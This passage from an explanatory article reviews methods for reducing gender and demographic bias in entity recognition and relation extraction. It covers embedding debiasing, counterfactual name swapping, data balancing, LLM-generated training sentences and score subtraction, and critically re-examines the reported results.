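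Unusual names leave more room for a gender effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled at least 10% of the unusual names in each category inconsistently across five similar sentences, which suggests that the scores for different labels were often close. The newer Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash found 92% to 93% of the unusual names, compared with 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pham and colleagues list gender among the questions for later work.

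A gender gap in zero-shot labelling is plausible, given how the systems compute labels and how names affect related tasks, but researchers have hardly measured it in current models. If the gap exists, it is probably small for popular names in strong models and larger for rare or ambiguous names in sentences with few clues.

GLiNER would be a good system to test because it computes a score for every label. Using matched pairs of names and a fixed list of labels, a researcher could subtract the place score from the person score for each name, then compare the results within each pair. This would reveal a consistent difference of, say, 0.3 even when GLiNER labels both names as persons.

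## Attempts to remove the gender difference

Most attempts to remove a gender difference change the training text or the embeddings, so only people who can train the system can use them. The earliest methods were designed to reduce stereotypes in word embeddings, such as the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", rather than differences in entity labels. Researchers later tried these methods on other tasks.

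### Deleting a gender direction

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed finding the part of an embedding that carries gender and deleting it. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, describe the method and compare it with two others. It works like this:

1. Find the gender direction g, as in the previous section, from ten pairs of words such as "man" and "woman".
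2. List the words that should keep their gender, such as "mother". The method starts with 218 of them and uses a simple classifier to find more.
3. For every other word, subtract the part of its embedding v that lies along g, where g has length 1: new v = v − (v · g)g
4. Adjust 52 gendered pairs so that both words of a pair are equally far from every neutral word.

If g is (1, 0) and the embedding of "engineer" is (−0.3, 0.8), step 3 changes it to (0, 0.8).

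Human judges found 68% fewer stereotypical analogies afterwards. But Gonen and Goldberg could still sort most words by their old gender associations. A single direction may also be too little to capture gender. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated step 1, the direction accounted for just over 40% of the variation within the pairs, compared with 60% in the original work.

The method also deleted information that the embeddings should have kept. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the best version of the method raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1% for embeddings trained on news and from 8.7% to 18.8% for embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

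Deleting the gender direction probably helps only a little with entity labels. In the previous section's formula for GLiNER, it sets the amount a to zero, so gender no longer affects the choice between person and place, but whatever makes "Charlotte" resemble a city stays in the embedding. ConceptNet's embeddings use an extended version of this method, and in the 2020 tests they still left a 14-point gap between Black women's and Black men's names.

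### Swapping gendered words

In 2018, Lu and colleagues proposed changing the training text. Their method, counterfactual data augmentation, copies the text and swaps the words of 124 gendered pairs in the copy, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". The model then trains on both versions.

Swapping gendered words would turn a text about Queen Elizabeth into one about a king called Elizabeth. Lu and colleagues therefore added a rule that leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person.

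Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this rule could strengthen stereotypes. If a text describes Tom as an executive and calls him "he", the copy is identical to the original, so "he" appears near "executive" twice. The objection seems overstated, because texts about named women duplicate "she" in the same way, and the ratio of "he" to "she" doesn't change. But the rule leaves every sentence about a named person unchanged, and those sentences matter most for recognising names.

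### Exchanging names in pairs

Hall Maudslay and colleagues solved this by swapping the names too. They used the US baby-name data to give each woman's name a fixed partner among the men's names.

Names swapped for each other should be about equally common and about equally specific to one gender. If "James" always became "Sybil", a rare name would appear in thousands of texts about men and become a new sign of a male context. "Taylor" is a poor partner for "John" because many people called Taylor are men, and renaming them John would not change the gender.

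Two numbers describe each name: p, its bearers of the more common gender, and s, its bearers of the other. The distance between names 1 and 2 is:

distance = √((p₁ − p₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²)

Here is an invented example with four names:

| Name | Bearers of the more common gender (p) | Bearers of the other gender (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (women) | 900 | 10 |
| Taylor (women) | 700 | 500 |
| Paul (men) | 800 | 5 |
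| Jordan (men) | 850 | 450 |

Pairing Anna with Paul and Taylor with Jordan gives distances of 100 and 158, a total of 258. Pairing Anna with Jordan and Taylor with Paul gives 443 and 505, a total of 948. The program chooses the first pairing because its total is smaller. Matching on p alone would produce the second, because Anna and Jordan differ by just 50 bearers. For the real data, a standard algorithm called the Hungarian method found the pairing with the smallest total distance among the 2,500 most common names of each gender.

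The researchers also stopped copying the text. Their program instead picks about half the documents at random and swaps all the names and gendered words in them. If 500 documents mention Thomas and 100 mention Emily, the name it is paired with, each name ends up in about 300. Making these swaps in a recogniser's training data would therefore reduce the shortage of women's names, one of the suspected causes of the gap. It would also put "Charlotte" in sentences that are clearly about a person.

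Names such as Rose and Mark are also ordinary words, so the program uses named entity recognition to find where they refer to people. For Wikipedia, the researchers processed the text with CoreNLP, the software that had labelled Charlotte a city in the 2019 test. The program doesn't exchange names that the recogniser misses, and these may be the names for which the exchange would be most useful. This problem doesn't arise in a collection such as CoNLL-2003, where people have already labelled the names.

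Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the exchange on word embeddings, not on a recogniser. They measured how clearly the most gendered words still formed two clusters afterwards. The exchange weakened this clustering by 58% in embeddings trained on news and 39% in those trained on Wikipedia, and no method without swapped names did as well. The longer word list doesn't explain this, because adding the same names to the direction-deleting method weakened the clusters by only 11% and 1%.

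Even so, much of the gender information remained. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia embeddings still assigned 88.9% of the previously gendered words to their old gender. The attempt only slightly reduced the embeddings' agreement with human judgements of word similarity, from 0.385 to 0.380 for news and from 0.368 to 0.362 for Wikipedia.

The name pairs assume two genders with equally many names, and they leave out nicknames. The word list also has odd entries, such as "manager" paired with "manageress". Swapping these words teaches the model that a manager is a man.

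### Trials on relation extraction

Gaut and colleagues tried several of these remedies on relation extraction, using the WikiGenderBias sentences. Their disparity score is the average gap in F1 between women and men across four relations, so a lower score is better.

| Remedy | F1 score | Disparity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.016 |
| Equal amounts of training data on women and men | 0.860 | 0.010 |
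| Adjusted embeddings | 0.902 | 0.016 |
| Swapped gendered words | 0.866 | 0.026 |

Balancing the data was the only method that reduced the disparity, but it also lowered F1 by 2.6 points. The disparity score averages the gaps for four relations, so a fall of 0.006 means the gaps shrank by a total of 0.024. That is about the size of the smallest gap for spouses in the original test, so the improvement is worthwhile but based on small differences.

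Adjusted embeddings made the system more accurate but not fairer. The gaps in this dataset may come from how Wikipedia writes about women, and changing the embedding of "engineer" doesn't change what each person's article says.

Swapping gendered words made the disparity worse, possibly because a simple swap produces text that contradicts itself. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes that changing gendered words without changing names can lead to nonsensical sentences. "Ada Reed and her husband, Ben" becomes "Ada Reed and his wife, Ben". Sentences about marriage contain many gendered words, so they would be affected most, but this explanation has not been tested.

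### Masking the names

The published version of the study by Gaut and colleagues also covers name masking, which replaces each name with a placeholder before the system reads the sentence. If every woman and man is called "E1" or "E2", the system can't treat their names differently. The researchers conclude that existing remedies, including masking, have a negative effect on relation extraction, because the systems rely heavily on surface cues. (That verdict is harsher than the table, where adjusted embeddings raised the F1 score.)

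Masking names probably lowers a model's performance less if the placeholder keeps each name's type. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, hiding the names completely lowered BERT's score on TACRED, but replacing each one with its type, such as "person", hardly changed it. This result may not hold for other datasets or for models that are not pretrained.

Name masking has to cover both training and use. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* points out that real text contains names, so a system trained without them can still encounter gender associations once people use it. Even masking names at both stages leaves "she", "wife" and the rest of the sentence in place.

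Masking names also does not remove the gender difference in entity recognition, because software must recognize a name before it can mask it. If the software labels Charlotte as a city when the text means a woman, it will mask her name as a place or leave it unmasked.

### More women's names for recognisers

The obvious remedy is to train a recogniser on more women's names. Scale AI did this with CoNLL-2003. It used a separate model to search two other collections, one of Reuters news and one of mixed American prose, for sentences likely to contain women's names. It then labelled those sentences and added them to CoNLL-2003 to create CoNLL-Balanced.

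The company says that its retrained system no longer did worse on women's names, though this result has the weaknesses discussed earlier. The new data may also contain too few ambiguous names. If the search model used to collect the sentences recognised women's names by the usual signs, it probably found many names like Emily and few like Charlotte. Scale AI released its labels, so other researchers can check this and repeat the retraining.

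Scale AI also argues that a developer cannot avoid bias by ignoring gender. A model may pick up gender from other features of the text, and without gender labels nobody can measure the gap. This is a good argument for labelling gender in test data, whatever remedy a developer chooses.

Xiao and colleagues ran a more informative experiment for hospital notes, because they varied the text and the names separately. They took sentences from either clinical records or Wikipedia and filled them with either popular names or a diverse set of 160 names, ten from each of their 16 groups. They then continued training two recognisers, spaCy and NeuroNER, on the resulting sentences. They tested the systems on different notes, using the ten remaining first names or last names from each group, so the systems couldn't succeed by memorising.

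Extra training on clinical text with diverse names raised overall recall and significantly reduced bias for most of the demographic attributes. Gender left little room for improvement, because the gaps between female and male names were only about 0.4 points for spaCy and 0.2 for NeuroNER before the training. NeuroNER's much larger differences by race and popularity are a better reason to use the method.

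The test names also came from the same 16 lists as the training names, so a hospital whose patients have names from other traditions may not see the same benefit.

### Balancing a large training set

Stranisci and colleagues returned to balancing because it was the only remedy that had worked for Gaut and colleagues. They balanced SREDFM, the large Wikipedia dataset they used to train their relation extractor before adapting it to smaller datasets. They kept every relation that involved a woman and added relations involving men until the numbers were equal. The balanced set has 836,638 examples, roughly a third of the relations in the full set.

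The table compares ordinary and balanced pretraining. The first four rows give the false positive balance introduced earlier, in percentage points. It is negative if a group makes up a smaller share of the system's wrong predictions than of the test data. "Global South" means people born in former colonies with a Human Development Index below 0.8.

| | SREDFM | CrossRE | NYT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ordinary | −3.5 | −5.8 | +0.6 |
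| Women, balanced | −2.9 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| Global South, ordinary | −1.7 | −6.7 | −1.6 |
| Global South, balanced | −0.3 | −9.9 | −5.9 |
| F1 score, ordinary | 71.1 | 52.0 | 88.5 |
| F1 score, balanced | 64.8 | 52.1 | 89.8 |

All three figures for women moved closer to zero. For people from the Global South, the imbalance shrank on SREDFM but grew by 3.2 points on CrossRE and 4.3 on NYT. Stranisci and colleagues describe smaller increases in their text because they compare the balanced system with one that had no pretraining on SREDFM. The rows above differ only in whether the pretraining data was balanced.

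They suggest that the harm arose because the share of people from the Global South fell from 18.9% to 16.9% when they balanced the data. This small change can't fully explain the harm, since the imbalance on SREDFM itself improved. Balancing by gender also changes which occupations, periods and countries the data covers, and any of these could affect the results.

Accuracy on SREDFM fell by more than six points, perhaps because the system had much less training data. The loss disappeared after the system was adapted to the smaller datasets. For women in CrossRE, however, skipping the pretraining gave the best balance in the study (−2.2), though it lowered F1 by more than seven points.

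The false positive balance is also a doubtful measure of fairness, as explained earlier. The change in recall for women would better show whether the remedy helps Beatrice, the engineer whose occupation was missing.

### Writing new sentences with a language model

Balancing a dataset by removing examples leaves less data, and real sentences about some groups are scarce. In 2025, Layegh, Payberah and Matskin used a four-step method in *IntersectionRE* to fill the gaps with sentences written by GPT-4.

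A program looks up each person's gender and citizenship in Wikidata and maps the country to one of five ancestry groups. It then calculates each group's share of the data and reports only the broadest groups below 15%. For example, if women as a whole are below 15%, it doesn't list Asian women separately.

**Count the missing records.** The number a group needs is:

gap = (threshold − group's share) × number of records

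In a dataset of 1,000 records with 31 about people of African ancestry, three of them women, the gap is (0.15 − 0.031) × 1,000 = 119.

To plan the additions, an optimiser searches for the smallest total number of new records that fills every gap and keeps the proportion of women in each ancestry group within set limits. In the example, women must make up between 14.5% and 50% of the enlarged group, so 19 to 72 of the 119 new records must be about women.

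GPT-4 receives a fact from Wikidata, such as Nelson Mandela's country of birth, with background from Wikipedia, and writes a sentence that states the fact. One check rejects sentences to which a smaller language model assigns too low a probability. Another uses ClaimBuster, software that scores how factual a statement looks. Neither check tests whether the sentence is true, so a fluent but false sentence could pass.

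Layegh and colleagues trained REBEL, a relation extractor built on a pretrained model, with and without the new sentences. Their disparity score is the average difference in F1 over all pairs of the ten groups, a different formula from the one Gaut and colleagues used. With the new sentences, the score on the news dataset NYT-10 fell from 0.226 to 0.080, and overall F1 rose from 0.782 to 0.845.

Those figures look excellent, but the scores for the separate groups tell a less simple story:

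| Ancestry | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 0.000 | 0.756 | 1.000 | 0.923 |
| Asian | 0.773 | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.861 |
| European/Western | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.890 | 0.755 |
| Latino/Caribbean | 0.889 | 0.911 | 1.000 | 0.911 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

An F1 score that rises from 0 to 1 almost certainly comes from very few test cases. African women make up 0.3% of the original data. A system that finds four facts and makes one false claim would score 0.889, which is the score for Latina and Caribbean women, so that group may be just as small.

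This one jump accounts for the entire fall in disparity. Without African women, the score for the other nine groups rises slightly, from 0.071 to 0.078.

The gender gap reversed after the remedy. Men had the higher score in all five ancestry groups before it, but women had the higher score in four groups afterwards and tied with men in the fifth. Among people of European or Western ancestry, who make up 71% of the data, a one-point gap in favour of men became a 13.5-point gap in favour of women.

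The rise in overall F1 is also puzzling, because the score for the largest group, European and Western men, fell by five points. If each group's share of the test data matched its share of the whole dataset, the average weighted by group size would be about 0.82 both before and after. The published overall scores must come from a different mix of people or a different kind of average.

The new data doesn't meet the stated threshold of 15% for each of the ten groups either, which is impossible because the shares would add up to 150%. Eight of the groups have about 7.8% each. If women and men are counted together, each ancestry group does have at least 15%. The share of European and Western women fell from 9.4% to 4.9% because the other groups grew.

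On Wiki-ZSL, a Wikipedia dataset, the disparity fell from 0.186 to 0.113 and F1 rose from 0.745 to 0.772. Much of the fall came from Asian women, whose score rose from 0.444 to 0.857, and these scores, too, are probably based on very few test cases. Without Asian women, the disparity still fell from 0.141 to 0.115, so this result is somewhat better evidence for the method.

Layegh and colleagues compared their method with oversampling, which repeats existing records from small groups. On NYT-10, F1 dropped to 0.642 and disparity rose to 0.272. Judging by the group shares, the program must have used each record about an African woman roughly 30 times, and a system can memorize such sentences without learning anything about new ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because the generated sentences expanded the dataset to about 1.9 times its original size, while oversampling expanded it to only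 1.5 times.

### Subtracting what the names suggest

Someone who uses a finished model can't apply any of these training remedies, but can sometimes correct its output. CORE, the method proposed in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, asks the model for a second prediction based on the names alone and subtracts it from the first. In simplified form:

corrected score = score from the full sentence − w × score from the names alone

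The weight w determines how much to subtract. Take the sentence "Ada Hall introduced Ben Hall to the mayor", with invented scores and w = 0.5:

| Relation | Full sentence | Names alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| No relation | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.85 |

The shared surname had led the model to answer "spouse". After the correction, it answers "no relation", which is right, because the sentence doesn't state that the two people are married.

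Layegh and colleagues describe CORE as a remedy for relying too much on names in general, but it could also reduce a gender effect. In the film-dialogue study, language models identified fewer romantic relationships when the two names were of the same gender. If the names alone produce that difference, subtracting the score based on names alone would remove part of it. Any effect that depends on the combination of a name and a sentence would remain.

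Subtraction would be a bad idea for entity labels because the name is usually the better evidence, so the correction would discard much of the information the system needs. CORE also requires the model's scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Other options without retraining

Changing the input works even when the model's scores are hidden. An abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository describes replacing each entity with similar ones to prevent a model from using memorized information about the original. Making this replacement in GPT-3.5's prompt reduced the share of answers about relations between entities that came from memory by up to 17.6 points. The method also improved pretrained models by 5.7 points on relation data unlike their training data when it was used in training.

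The experiments were not about gender, and substituting similar names may be the wrong way to remove a gender effect. Women's names tend to lie close together in a model's embeddings, so the nearest substitute for "Emily" is probably another woman's name. The user would have to choose a name of the other gender or a neutral placeholder instead.

For relation extraction, a user could run each sentence twice, once as written and once with the names and gendered words swapped for those of the other gender, and have a person check any sentence where the answers differ. This doubles the computation and catches only errors that depend on the names and gendered words, not those that come from the way a text describes women.

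For redaction, a user can combine two tools and remove everything that either one marks. Take Google's and Microsoft's tools and the New York names from the customer-service test. If the two tools' errors were independent, the share of names missed by both would be the product of their miss rates:

female names: 0.398 × 0.251 = 10.0%

male names: 0.331 × 0.253 = 8.4%

The gap would shrink from 6.7 points with Google's tool alone to 1.6 points. In practice, both miss rates would be higher than estimated because the tools share many errors. Names such as Egypt and Asia are difficult for all of them. The combination also removes more words that aren't names. That is usually acceptable in a redacted document, but in a knowledge base the same errors would add people who don't exist.

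Users of a large language model can also rewrite its instructions, as Walia and colleagues did for their redaction tool. For instance, a user could tell the model that a word like "Charlotte" or "Virginia" may be a person's name and that it should check the rest of the sentence. Anyone who tries this should repeat the name-swap test with the new prompt, on names the prompt doesn't mention.
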